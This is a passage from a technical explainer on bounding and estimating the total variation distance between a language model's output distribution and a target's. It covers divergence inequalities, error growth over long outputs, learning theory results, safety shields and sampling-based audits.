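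### Chi-squared divergence and the density ratio

Chi-squared divergence averages the squared relative error:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))²/Q(x), with TV ≤ ½√χ².

The inequality again comes from Cauchy–Schwarz, since the average size of the relative error under Q, which is 2TV, is at most the square root of its average square. The bound is vacuous once χ² reaches 4, but Sason and Verdú list an alternative, χ²/(1 + χ²), which applies when χ² is at least 1 and gives 0.8 at χ² = 4. KL is never more than ln(1 + χ²), so a limit on chi-squared also limits KL. However, two distributions can have a modest KL but a very large chi-squared if P makes some outputs far more likely than Q does.

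When the two distributions are close on every output, KL is about half of chi-squared, so the two bounds on TV are nearly equal. In the yes-or-no example, χ²(P‖Q) is 0.257, which gives a bound of 0.254, compared with 0.250 from Pinsker.

The maximum density ratio, c, is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x) over all outputs. Its logarithm is the max-divergence, which researchers use in differential privacy, as *Privacy-Aware Rejection Sampling* (2021) explains. If P never gives an output more than c times the probability that Q gives it, then

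TV ≤ 1 − 1/c.

Rejection sampling shows why. Suppose we draw an output from Q and keep it with probability P(x)/(cQ(x)). On average we keep 1/c of the draws, and the kept draws follow P. To build a coupling, we use every draw from Q as the first system's output. The second system uses the same output if we kept it, and a fresh draw from P if we rejected it. The first system then follows Q and the second follows P. Their outputs agree with probability at least 1/c, so TV is at most 1 − 1/c. The earlier model that draws uniformly from half of its target's outputs reaches this limit, with c = 2 and TV = 0.5.

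For the yes-or-no example, the four measures give these bounds:

| Measure | Value | Upper bound on TV |
|---|---|---|
| KL(P‖Q), with Pinsker | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| KL(Q‖P), with Pinsker | 0.133 | 0.258 |
| H² | 0.032 | 0.250 |
| χ²(P‖Q) | 0.257 | 0.254 |
| χ²(Q‖P) | 0.317 | 0.281 |
| Largest P/Q | 2 | 0.500 |
| Largest Q/P | 2.5 | 0.600 |

The density ratio gives the loosest bounds here because it depends on a single output. "Yes, probably" is twice as likely under P as under Q, so c = 2, and the bound 1 − 1/c = 0.50 allows for every output of P having that ratio. A theorem of Sason and Verdú tightens the bound by multiplying it by the probability that P produces an output that is more likely under P than under Q. That probability is 0.6, so the bound falls from 0.50 to 0.30.

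### A behaviour the target never shows

Suppose a model prints a stored password in 1% of its outputs, and its target is the model's distribution with those outputs removed and the probabilities of all others scaled up by 1/0.99. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (2023) shows that removing an event from a distribution and rescaling the rest gives a distribution whose TV from the original is exactly the event's probability, so the TV here is 0.01.

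The target's probability for each output it can produce is 1/0.99 times the model's, so the KL divergence of the target from the model is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01005. Pinsker's inequality then gives a bound of 0.071 and Bretagnolle–Huber gives 0.1, about seven and ten times the true distance of 0.01. The KL divergence of the model from the target is infinite, because the model can produce the password and the target cannot, so neither inequality gives a useful bound in that direction.

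The bounds are loose because of the square root. If the model printed the password once in 10,000 outputs, TV and KL would both be about 0.0001, but Pinsker's bound would only fall to 0.0071, about 70 times the true distance. The inequality must also hold for other pairs of distributions with the same KL. A coin that lands heads 50% of the time and one that lands heads 57% of the time also have a KL of about 0.01, and their TV is 0.07. A KL of 0.01 might come from a small shift in common behaviour or from an entirely new behaviour in 1% of outputs.

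For this pair, chi-squared, taken in the finite direction, gives a bound of 0.050, and Hellinger gives 0.1. The density ratio, which gave the worst bound in the yes-or-no example, gives exactly 0.01 here, because the target is never more than 1/0.99 times as likely as the model to produce any given output. Anyone who can compute several of these bounds should use the smallest.

The direction of the KL divergence also affects what a developer can learn from it. Reinforcement-learning penalties usually use the KL of the model from its reference. In the password case, this KL is infinite even though TV is only 0.01, because the model does something its reference never does. A finite value would guarantee that the model cannot produce any output that is impossible for its reference. Training on text uses the opposite direction, the KL of the target from the model. No sample from the target contains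 the password, so the behaviour affects this KL only by making the model's probabilities for everything else 1% too low.

Conversely, a large KL does not imply a large TV. Sason and Verdú note that TV can be arbitrarily small while KL is finite but arbitrarily large. For finite sets of outputs, they prove an upper bound on KL in terms of TV, KL(P‖Q) ≤ ln(1 + 2TV²/m), where m is Q's smallest probability for any output. This bound is weak for language models because m is tiny. There are more than 10⁵⁰⁰ possible outputs of a hundred tokens, so m is below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, and even a TV of 0.01 guarantees at best that KL is below about 1,143 nats.

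### Rare events without the square root

For rare harms, skipping the conversion to TV can avoid much of this looseness. The proof of Pinsker's inequality replaces q(1 − q) with its largest value, ¼. For an event with a probability of one in a million, q(1 − q) is about one millionth, so k grows far faster than the value ¼ implies.

To guarantee through TV that a one-in-a-million harm stays at or below two in a million, TV must be at most 10⁻⁶. Pinsker's inequality guarantees a TV that small only if KL is at most 2 × 10⁻¹². A larger KL is enough if we bound the probability of harm directly. Let p and q be the probabilities of harm under the target and the model, and let k(p, q) be the KL that remains after merging all outputs into "harmful" and "harmless". Merging cannot increase KL, so k(p, q) is at most the KL of the target from the model. Since k(10⁻⁶, 2 × 10⁻⁶) is about 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, any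 KL below that keeps the probability of harm below two in a million. This limit is about 150,000 times larger than the one from Pinsker's inequality.

No simple formula gives the largest q for a given p and KL, but a computer can find it easily. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, recommends this numerical approach and also gives a "refined Pinsker's inequality" for calculations by hand. If p is the target's harm probability and q the model's, then

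q ≤ p + √(2p × KL) + 2KL,

where KL is again that of the target from the model. In the password example, p is zero, and the formula limits the model's rate to 0.020. Pinsker's inequality allowed 0.071, and the true rate is 0.01.

A similar result holds for the direction that reinforcement learning uses. *On f-Divergences* (2018) restates a theorem that bounds how far one distribution's probability for an event can exceed a chosen multiple of the other's. With a multiple of 2, the theorem implies that

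model's harm probability ≤ 2 × target's harm probability + 0.80 × KL(model‖target).

If the target's harm probability is one in a million and KL is 0.0001, Pinsker's inequality allows the model a harm probability of 0.0071, while this inequality allows only 0.00008. It avoids the square root on the KL term by allowing the model twice the target's rate. The KL term is still added to that rate, so KL must be small compared with the harm probability the developer will accept.

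### A bound from the size of the weights

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, derive a TV bound without measuring any divergence. It applies to a single next-token distribution, comparing the model's with the true one for the language. In the first version of the paper, the bound is

TV ≤ √(2 × max{ln T + 2B/τ, ln(1/c₀)}).

Here T is the vocabulary size, τ is the temperature, and B is a limit on the total size of the weights in the model's last layer. The paper also assumes the true probability of every next token is at least c₀.

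The last layer gives each token a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Because the model normalises the layer's inputs, each score divided by the temperature τ lies between −B/τ and B/τ. The model therefore gives every token a probability of at least 1/(T × e^(2B/τ)). Together with c₀, this lower bound limits the log ratio between the model's probability and the true one, and a Hellinger inequality converts that limit into the bound on TV.

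The bound can never fall below 1, because that would require ln T to be less than ½, and a vocabulary of only two tokens already has ln T = 0.69. If every weight in the last layer were zero, the bound would be 1.18 for two tokens and 4.88 for the Qwen vocabulary of 151,643 tokens. Raising the temperature reduces the contribution of the weights but cannot bring the bound below these values.

Realistic weights make the bound much larger. Zekri and colleagues estimate that B is about T√r in practice, where r is the length of the model's internal vectors. For the same vocabulary, with r = 4,096 and a temperature of 1, B is about 9.7 million and the bound is about 6,230. A second version of their analysis also limits the weights in the other layers, and its constant grows exponentially with the number of layers.

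Some of this excess comes from an unnecessary factor of 2 under the square root. The paper's lemma requires a limit on half the log ratio, but the proof inserts the limit on the whole log ratio. Without that factor, the bound can fall below 1 for a vocabulary of two tokens, but not for three. The density-ratio inequality converts the limit better because it always gives a bound below 1, but for the Qwen vocabulary with zero weights that bound is 0.999993.

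A bound computed only from a model's vocabulary, temperature and weight sizes is the same for a trained model and an untrained one that share those values. Using a different inequality doesn't help, because these inputs contain no information about what the model has learned. A useful bound needs some evidence of how well the model's probabilities match the target's.

The paper's main theorem holds even if the bound exceeds 1, because it uses the bound only as a constant that limits how much any one position can change the average. Under the theorem, for N training tokens, the true average TV is at most the average over the training sequence plus a term proportional to 1/√N. Since TV never exceeds 1, the trivial bound of 1 would have given a stronger theorem. If the training sequences were independent, reducing the extra term to 0.01 with 95% confidence would take about 2.9 trillion tokens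 with the paper's constant and the weights above, but only about 18,000 with the trivial bound. Both figures describe how quickly the average settles for a fixed model, not how much text a model needs to learn a language.

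## How do small differences per token add up over a long output?

The bound of Zekri and colleagues covers a single next-token distribution, but a model may write thousands of tokens in one answer, and each token affects all later ones. Two systems can have almost identical next-token distributions at every step and still have very different distributions over long answers. How fast the distance grows with length depends on how the systems differ and on how the model learned.

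### Adding the per-token distances

Let P be the target and Q the model, each writing n tokens. Imagine a hybrid that takes its first k tokens from P and then continues with Q. At k = 0 the hybrid is Q, and at k = n it is P. Raising k by one changes the distribution at a single position. Before that position, both hybrids have a prefix written by P, and after it, both continue with Q. The shared continuation cannot add to the distance, so the TV between neighbouring hybrids is the TV between the two next-token distributions at that position, averaged over prefixes written by P. By the triangle inequality, the distance from Q to P is at most the sum of these n steps:

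TV(P, Q) ≤ Σₜ E[TV(P(· | prefix), Q(· | prefix))], with t running from 1 to n and prefixes drawn from P.

*Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (Ji, Ke and colleagues, 2023) states this sum bound for text generators. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, 2026) proves it by the hybrid argument above.

In the yes-or-no example, the distance for the first token is 0.10. For the second token, it is 0.20 after "Yes" and 0.25 after "No". The target gives "Yes" probability 0.6 and "No" probability 0.4, so the average distance for the second token is 0.22. Adding the first token's 0.10 gives an upper bound of 0.32. The true distance for the full output is 0.20, lower than the bound because the model's errors partly cancel. The model gives "Yes" too little probability but gives "certainly" too much probability after "Yes",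 so its probability for "Yes, certainly" is off by only 0.05.

The prefixes in the formula come from the target, so they are real text if the target is a source of real text. The bound still allows for the familiar worry that a model trained on real text goes astray once it has to continue its own mistakes. It counts the first departure from the target as a complete failure, so nothing the model writes afterwards can push the distance above the bound.

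The sum bound also gives a minimum for the average difference per token when the distance between whole outputs is known. Price and colleagues measured a distance of 0.59 between two programs that wrote 500-token stories with the same weights. The programs' next-token distributions must therefore have differed by at least about 0.0012 (0.59/500) on average.

Ji and colleagues wanted a training objective based on TV but did not know the target's next-token probabilities, so they compared the model with the token that actually came next in the training text. The TV between that single token and the model's distribution is one minus the model's probability for the token, and averaging this gives an upper bound on the per-token distance. Computing the bound does not require the target's probabilities, but it is very loose. If the target chooses evenly among ten tokens, the bound is 0.9 even for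 a perfect model, and the sum over two tokens is 1.8.

### The coupling bound and the chain rule for KL

If the next-token distance is at most ε after every possible prefix, the coupling argument for n independent uses of a system also works for the n tokens of one output. As long as the two outputs agree so far, the best coupling of the next tokens keeps them in agreement with probability at least 1 − ε, so

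TV(P, Q) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

The coupling bound, 1 − (1 − ε)^n, is slightly tighter than the sum bound, nε, but it requires the per-token distance to be at most ε after every prefix, not just on average. For example, suppose the first token picks one of 1,000 later positions at random, and the model and target agree everywhere except at that position, where they never choose the same token. The average distance at each of the 1,000 positions is 0.001, but the distance between whole outputs is 1. The sum bound gives exactly 1, while applying the coupling bound to the average would incorrectly give 0.63.

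KL divergence needs no inequality here, because it splits exactly into contributions from individual tokens. This is the chain rule:

KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ E[KL(P(· | prefix)‖Q(· | prefix))], again with prefixes drawn from P.

In the yes-or-no example, the first token contributes 0.020 nats and the second contributes 0.105 on average, which add up to the full 0.125.

The table below shows what a per-token TV of 0.001 or a per-token KL of 0.001 nats guarantees at different output lengths. The last two columns use the Pinsker and Bretagnolle–Huber inequalities to convert the total KL into upper bounds on TV.

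| Tokens | Sum bound | Coupling bound | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.141 |
| 200 | 0.200 | 0.181 | 0.316 | 0.426 |
| 2,000 | 2.000 | 0.865 | 1.000 | 0.930 |
| 20,000 | 20.000 | >0.9999 | 3.162 | >0.9999 |

At 2,000 tokens (a few pages of text), the sum bound and Pinsker's inequality are vacuous, and the other two bounds are nearly vacuous. To guarantee a TV of at most 0.01 at that length, a developer would need a per-token TV of at most 0.000005 or a per-token KL of at most 0.0000001 nats.

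The distance can grow as fast as the coupling bound allows. Suppose that at each position the model has a 0.1% chance of writing a token that the target never uses, and otherwise matches the target. After 2,000 tokens, 86.5% of the model's outputs contain such a token, so the distance is 0.865, which equals the coupling bound. But if each token is a coin flip, fair under the target and 50.1% heads under the model, the distance after 2,000 tokens is only about 0.036. The per-token TV is again 0.001, but the expected excess of heads is small compared with the random variation in the count.

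These two cases have the same per-token TV, but the chain rule for KL distinguishes them. With the forbidden token, the KL of the target from the model is 0.001 nats per token, which totals 2 nats and gives a bound of 0.93. With the biased coin, it is 0.000002 nats per token, which totals 0.004 nats and gives a Pinsker bound of 0.045. As the model approaches the target, the sum bound and the true distance both go to zero, and Ji and colleagues note that the bound becomes tight. In the coin example, though, the sum stays more than fifty times the true distance no matter how small the bias becomes.

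The total variation distance between two systems' output distributions never decreases as the outputs get longer. Truncating the outputs of both systems at the same length cannot increase the distance, so the distance over the first 100 tokens is at most the distance over the first 1,000.

### When longer texts are no harder to learn

These calculations take the per-token distance as fixed. But in training, a longer text gives the learner more evidence about each error, which can completely offset the effect of length (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*).

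They study imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's recorded actions. Learning to write text by predicting the next token is a special case. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite class Π of models, the target is one of them, and the learner picks the model that gives the highest probability to m training texts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between that model and the target is then at most 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/m. This version of the Hellinger distance leaves out the factor of ½. With the ½ included, as in the previous section,

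H² ≤ ln(|Π|/δ)/m.

The bound does not depend on the length of the texts because its proof treats each text as one outcome. The learner can prefer a wrong model Q to the target P only if Q gives the training texts at least as high a probability as P does, which means that the product of the ratios Q(x)/P(x) over all m texts is at least 1. By Markov's inequality, the chance of this is at most the expected square root of the product. For one text, the expected value of √(Q(x)/P(x)) is Σ √(P(x)Q(x)), which is 1 − H². For m independent texts it is (1 − H²)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−mH²). A model with H² above ln(|Π|/δ)/m therefore has a chance below δ/|Π| of being preferred to the target, and the chance that any such model is preferred is at most δ.

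For a class of a million models, a million training texts and δ = 0.05, H² is at most 0.000017 and TV is at most 0.0058. If the target is deterministic, meaning each prompt has only one possible output, TV is at most 2H², which lowers the bound to 0.000034.

Earlier theoretical predictions were more pessimistic. They were based on how often the learner chose the wrong action and on the assumption that one mistake could ruin every later step, as when a self-driving car drifts off the road. Foster and colleagues tested their own prediction by training imitators on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with the total reward scaled to the same range at every length. The gap between the imitators' reward and the expert's did not grow with task length, and in the Atari game it shrank slightly. Performance was also largely independent of length in simplified text-generation tests, though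 those results were less clear-cut.

The size of the class limits what this theorem can guarantee about a real language model. For a model with a billion 16-bit parameters, ln |Π| is about 11 billion. The bound is vacuous until the learner has more than 11 billion independent training texts, and guaranteeing a TV of 0.01 would take about 220 trillion. The bound can also depend on length through |Π|. If a model has separate parameters for each position, ln |Π| grows in proportion to the number of positions. Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, avoid this by using the same parameters at every position.

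### When no model in the class matches the target

The theorem also assumes that the target is in the class. This assumption is unlikely to hold for a model of limited size trained on the whole internet, or for a small model trained to copy a larger one. When it fails, the same training method can produce errors that grow with the length of the output.

Suppose each text is a string of the letters a and b. In 99% of texts, each letter is an a with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The remaining 1% are corrupted and contain only b's. The learner's class contains every model that writes a with some fixed probability, so no model in it can represent the mixture. The model with probability 0.9 is within 0.01 of the target in TV at any length. But maximum likelihood picks the model whose probability matches the overall frequency of a, which is 0.891. This difference has little effect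 at 20 tokens, where the learned model's TV distance from the target is about 0.05, but the distance rises to about 0.49 at 2,000 tokens and 0.86 at 10,000.

The 0.891 model does better on the training objective because the objective averages log-probabilities. With 2,000 tokens, a corrupted text has a log-probability about 172 nats higher under the 0.891 model than under the 0.9 model. An ordinary text's log-probability is only 0.86 nats higher under the 0.9 model on average. Although only 1% of texts are corrupted, they add about 1.7 nats per text to the overall average in favour of the 0.891 model, which is more than the ordinary texts add in favour of the 0.9 model.

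Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study how much of this growth a learner can avoid. They look for guarantees of the form

H²(learned model, target) ≤ C × H²(best model in the class, target) + an error that vanishes with more data.

The approximation factor C is at least 1, and the growth with length is harmless if C stays constant as texts get longer.

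With unlimited computing power, a learner can achieve a constant C by using the ρ-estimator, a statistical method that compares every pair of models in the class. For each pair, it gives each training text a score between −1 and 1 that depends on the ratio of the two models' probabilities for that text. It then picks the model that loses by the least in its worst comparison. In the example with a's and b's, the corrupted texts can contribute at most 0.01 to the average score, while the ordinary texts contribute about 0.19 in favour of the 0.9 model, so that model wins. The method is impractical for large classes because it needs too many comparisons.

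For ordinary next-token training, C is proportional to the length n times the logarithm of the largest ratio between the target's probability for a token and a model's. If some model in the class gives zero probability to a token that the target uses, C can be infinite. Rohatgi and colleagues remove some of these problems, but not the factor of n. When a small model learns from a larger one whose token probabilities are available, mixing a little of the larger model's probability into the training objective removes the dependence on the largest ratio. Training several models on separate parts of the data and choosing among them with the ρ-estimator makes the result more reliable, and the choice takes little computation because there are only a few models to compare.

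They also prove that every method that minimises a sum of per-token losses incurs a factor proportional to n in some cases, even with unlimited data. They acknowledge a weakness in this general result, which is that the best model's squared distance from the target in their construction is only 2⁻ⁿ. For 2,000 tokens, multiplying that by 2,000 has no practical effect. But for the standard log loss, they give examples in which the best model's distance is large enough for the growth to matter.

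A different algorithm might avoid the factor of n and still run in reasonable time. Rohatgi and colleagues examine this for autoregressive linear models, which choose each token with a softmax over fixed features of the text so far. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can achieve a constant C for these models, or even one that grows like a power of ln n. This does not rule out a factor such as √n. For a vocabulary of two tokens, they give an efficient algorithm that reduces C to about n/K for any fixed K, though it needs more computation as K grows.

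A factor of n weakens the guarantee much more than a constant factor does. Suppose the best model in the class has H² = 0.0001, which guarantees a TV of at most 0.014. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a factor of n = 2,000 raises the upper bound on H² to 0.2, which guarantees only that TV is at most 0.6.

Next-token training still avoids the growth if some model in the class is close to the target in chi-squared divergence, which is large when a model makes some outputs far too unlikely. The corrupted texts don't meet this condition, because the 0.9 model gives a text of 2,000 b's a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, while the target gives it 0.01.

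### KL can grow while coverage does not

Even when the target is in the class, a sum of per-token KL divergences can make a model look much worse than it is. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-parameter class of models in which any learner that picks a model from the class has at least a 25% chance of incurring a KL of at least n/(4m), where n is the length and m is the number of training texts. With 1,000 training texts, this lower bound is 0.5 nats for outputs of 2,000 tokens and 5 nats for outputs of 20,000. The squared Hellinger distance has no such dependence on length, by the theorem of Foster and colleagues.

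KL and TV can differ this much because KL is an average that a few outputs with enormous log ratios can dominate. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is of a kind that never appeared in training. The model's KL is 0.5 nats per token on those prompts and zero on all others. Over 2,000 tokens, the KL is 1,000 nats on the unfamiliar prompts, which averages to 1 nat over all prompts. Pinsker's inequality then gives an upper bound of 0.71 on the average TV. But the average TV is at most 0.001 at any output length, because only one prompt in a thousand is affected.

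Chen and colleagues propose a measure that counts such outputs without regard to how extreme their ratios are. The coverage profile at N is the probability that an output drawn from the target is at least N times as probable under the target as under the model:

Cov(N) = P(P(x)/Q(x) ≥ N).

A low value means good coverage. The measure comes from best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a scoring program keeps the best. If the model gives a correct answer a tenth of the probability it should have, about ten times as many attempts will usually make up for it, but if it gives the answer a billionth of that probability, no realistic number will. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed.

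A low KL guarantees good coverage, since Cov(N) ≤ KL/(ln N − 1) for N of at least e. With a KL of 2 nats, this bound guarantees a Cov(N) of at most 0.1 only when N is at least about 1.3 billion. Because KL can grow in proportion to output length, the N needed for the same guarantee can grow exponentially with length.

Results were much better than this in experiments by Chen and colleagues, who trained models on versions of a graph-reasoning task with three different output lengths. By the end of training, KL was proportional to length, but coverage did not depend on it. They also compared checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. KL fell steadily throughout, but coverage sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted best-of-N success about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N. Choosing a checkpoint by its coverage, through a tournament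 of pairwise comparisons, gave better results than choosing the one with the lowest KL.

The evidence comes from a synthetic task whose target distribution the researchers knew. Nobody can compute KL or coverage for ordinary text, because both require the target's probabilities. Practical training also differs from exact maximum likelihood. Chen and colleagues find that, for autoregressive linear models, standard stochastic gradient descent improves coverage but brings back a dependence on length. Rescaling the gradients removes that dependence.

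A small TV implies good coverage. The model gives the outputs that Cov(N) counts at most 1/N of their probability under the target, so TV is at least (1 − 1/N) × Cov(N). But good coverage doesn't imply a small TV. Coverage measures what the model leaves out, so it can miss harmful outputs, which are usually something the model adds. For example, a model that copies the target half the time and writes malware the other half has perfect coverage for every N above 2, although its TV from a harmless target is 0.5.

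For harm, the useful quantity is the same measure with the two systems swapped: the probability that an output drawn from the model is at least N times as probable under the model as under the target. Harmful outputs below that ratio have a total probability of at most N times the target's harm rate, so

Q(harm) ≤ N × P(harm) + Q(Q(x)/P(x) ≥ N).

This last term is at most TV/(1 − 1/N), so a small TV keeps it small. If the target is in the class, the theorem of Foster and colleagues therefore limits the term, though only as tightly as it limits TV. Good coverage does not limit the term, because Cov(N) counts only outputs drawn from the target.

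### Text that must follow a pattern

A per-step bound is most useful when a developer can choose how small each step's error is, as in Sun and Meel's system, NFA-LM. The system makes a language model write text that fits a regular expression, such as a sentence in which some keyword appears on both sides of the word "and". At each step, it multiplies the model's probability for every candidate token by the probability that the finished text will fit the pattern.

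Computing that second probability exactly is intractable for a full language model, so NFA-LM uses a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of text trained on the language model's outputs. Even then, exact calculation can take exponential time for some patterns, so NFA-LM estimates the probability by sampling, with a relative error of about ε that the user sets in advance. Sun and Meel show that the average relative error at a step bounds the TV between the exact and approximate next-token distributions. The sum bound then gives a TV of at most nε over n tokens, provided the sampling estimates stay within the set error, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ.

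In the tests, ε was 0.1 and outputs had up to 64 tokens, so the guaranteed bound was 6.4, which is vacuous. The measured errors were far smaller. For one model, a brute-force program could finish the exact calculation on 232 of the 500 test cases, and the largest relative error was 0.00315. If that figure held for every prefix, the sum bound over 64 tokens would be about 0.20. But the 232 cases were probably the easier ones, so 0.20 is only an indication of the bound for the full set.

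To guarantee a TV of at most 0.1 over 64 tokens, a user would have to lower ε to about 0.0016. The theoretical running time grows with 1/ε², so this setting would take about 4,000 times as long as the one in the tests. Doubling the text length while keeping the same total TV would multiply the running time by at least another sixteen, because ε has to be halved and the running time also grows with the square of the length. The guarantee is therefore practical only for short texts.

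The target in this theorem is the output distribution that exact calculation with the hidden Markov model would give. Sun and Meel do not bound its distance from the language model's own distribution over texts that fit the pattern, so even a very small ε does not guarantee that the output stays close to that distribution.

### Checking an action a few steps ahead

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) applies the same bound to an agent acting in an unfamiliar environment. The target is the true probability of each possible next state after each action, and the learned model is an estimate of those probabilities based on the agent's experience.

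RECREG trains one policy to earn reward and a backup policy to stay safe. When the first policy proposes an action, a "shield" calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then follows the backup policy. If the risk is too high, the backup policy chooses the action instead. The shield has to calculate this risk with the learned model, so errors in the model could make a dangerous action look safe.

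If the learned probabilities are within α of the true ones in TV for every state and action, the sum bound limits the TV between real and predicted paths of t steps to αt. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that any danger appears within a fixed number of steps, H*. For example, a car that is already too close to an obstacle to brake will hit it within seconds. A per-step TV of at most ε′/H* then limits the error in the calculated risk to at most ε′. The shield lowers its risk limit by ε′, so the model's errors cannot make it allow an action whose true risk is over the original limit.

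The shield starts a new prediction from the agent's actual state at every step, so the model's errors accumulate only over the next H* steps. A long run therefore does not weaken this calculation the way a long text weakens a bound on a language model. The accepted risks still add up over the run, and their total must stay within the overall risk the developer allows.

The agent can also reduce the per-step TV by gathering data. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that it is small enough once the agent has tried every action in every state a sufficient number of times, which grows with (H*/ε′)². With 100 states, four actions, a horizon of ten steps, ε′ = 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, the constants in their proof give about 157 million trials of each action in each state. If the developer divides an overall risk of 5% equally over a 50-step run, each step may carry a risk of only 0.001. Since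 ε′ has to be smaller than that, the number of trials rises more than a hundredfold.

These are worst-case figures, and the shield did well with much less data. In grid worlds, a small version of Pac-Man and similar environments, RECREG reached the required safety level in almost all cases, and most of the shortfalls were in the larger environments. Goodall and Belardinelli also built a version that uses a neural network to predict what happens next, for the Atari game Seaquest and other tasks with images as input. It had few safety violations and earned more reward than the methods they compared it with. But an agent cannot visit every possible image many times, so nobody knows the network's largest per-step error, and this version's safety guarantee assumes that the error is small enough.

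## How is the distance measured when both models can be queried?

When bounds built from per-token differences are vacuous, an auditor who can query both models can instead use random sampling to estimate the distance between whole outputs, with a known margin of error. *Total Variation Distance Estimation through Domain Reduction* (Bhattacharyya, Cormode and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that calculating this distance exactly is #P-complete, as hard as any problem in a large class of counting problems, even when both distributions choose every token independently.

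### Scoring each output by its density ratio

To compare a target P with a model Q, the auditor draws outputs from P. For each output x, the auditor adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens under each model, which gives P(x) and Q(x), and computes the score

max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x)).

The average score is the estimate of TV.

In the yes-or-no example, "Yes, probably" has probability 0.30 under the target P and 0.15 under Q, so it scores 0.5. "No, probably" has probabilities 0.30 and 0.25, so it scores about 0.167. The two "certainly" answers are more likely under Q and score 0. The expected score under P is 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.167 = 0.20, which is the true distance.

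The general proof takes one line:

Σ P(x) × max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x)) = Σ max(0, P(x) − Q(x)) = TV(P, Q).

The last sum is the total excess of P over Q, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. The estimator is therefore unbiased, meaning its expected value is the true distance. Sampling from P never produces an output with P(x) = 0, so the ratio is always defined. The ratio cannot be negative, so every score lies between 0 and 1.

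The method goes back to *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data* (Canonne and Rubinfeld, 2014), which studied algorithms that can both draw samples and look up the probability of any outcome. One of its examples was Google's published model of five-word sequences, which came with the texts behind it. Estimating the distance between two arbitrary distributions from samples alone takes a number of samples almost proportional to the number of possible outcomes, but when lookups are also available, the number of samples needed does not depend on the number of outcomes. This makes the method practical for language models, and Price and colleagues adapted it to models that generate one token at a time.

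The auditor can draw outputs from either model, but the scores may vary much more with one than with the other. For the model that prints a stored password in 1% of its outputs, every output drawn from the password-free target is 0.99 times as likely under the model as under the target, so every score is exactly 0.01. If the auditor instead draws from the model and swaps P and Q in the formula, 1% of the outputs score 1 and the rest score 0. The expected score is 0.01 either way, but fifty outputs from the model would probably contain no password and give an estimate of zero.

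Price and colleagues also use a symmetric version for noisy probabilities. They draw half the outputs from each model and score each output x as |P(x) − Q(x)|/(P(x) + Q(x)). These scores also lie between 0 and 1 and average to TV.

### How many outputs does an estimate need?

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average can stray. For N independent scores between 0 and 1, the probability that their average misses its expected value by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for N gives

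N = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

| Margin of error | Outputs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 |
| 0.001 | 1,844,440 |
| 0.000001 | about 1.8 × 10¹² |

Making the margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many outputs. At 500 tokens per output, the last row would require about 900 trillion tokens. Raising the confidence takes far fewer additional outputs than narrowing the margin. At a margin of 0.01, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence only about doubles the number of outputs, to 38,005.

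Canonne and Rubinfeld prove that no other method can do much better in general. Their proof uses the problem of telling a fair coin from one whose probability of heads is slightly higher, by ε, which takes a number of flips proportional to 1/ε². They use the coin's flips to build a distribution whose distance from the uniform distribution reveals the coin's bias. An algorithm that estimated distances with far fewer than 1/ε² queries could therefore solve the coin problem with fewer flips than it requires, which is impossible.

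Detecting whether two models differ is easier than measuring by how much. If TV is at least 0.01, at least 1% of the target's outputs are more probable under the target than under the model, so a sample of about 300 outputs from the target will include such an output with at least 95% probability. However, this test needs exact probabilities, which real software often does not provide.

The same formula covers a collection of prompts. If the auditor draws a new random prompt for each output, the scores average to the mean TV over the collection, and 738 outputs are still enough for a margin of 0.05. Checking 1,000 prompts separately would take about 2,120 outputs per prompt, or more than two million in total, to have 95% confidence that all 1,000 estimates are within 0.05.

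### Turning an estimate into an upper confidence bound

A safety claim only needs protection against underestimating the distance. The one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

TV ≤ average score + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)).

With 18,445 outputs, an average score of 0.20 gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.209.

The margin in this formula is the same whether the average is 0.5 or almost zero, which is wasteful for small distances. Scores between 0 and 1 can average close to zero only if nearly all of them are close to zero, so they vary little. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* gives a bound that takes advantage of this:

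TV ≤ average + √(2 × average × ln(1/δ)/N) + 2 ln(1/δ)/N.

This is the refined Pinsker inequality with ln(1/δ)/N in place of the KL divergence. As before, solving the underlying two-outcome KL inequality numerically gives a tighter bound. Suppose 18,445 outputs have an average score of 0.0001. Hoeffding's inequality then gives an upper confidence bound of 0.0091, the formula gives 0.0006, and the numerical solution gives 0.0004.

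The smaller the distance, the larger the reduction in sample size. If the average score is one in a million, about 9.8 million outputs are enough for an upper confidence bound of two in a million. With Hoeffding's inequality, the same bound would require about 1.5 trillion outputs. This does not contradict the lower bound of Canonne and Rubinfeld, because the distances in their hard cases are close to one half.

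All of these bounds require independent scores and a sample size that the auditor fixes in advance. An auditor who keeps drawing outputs until the bound looks good enough can no longer claim 95% confidence.

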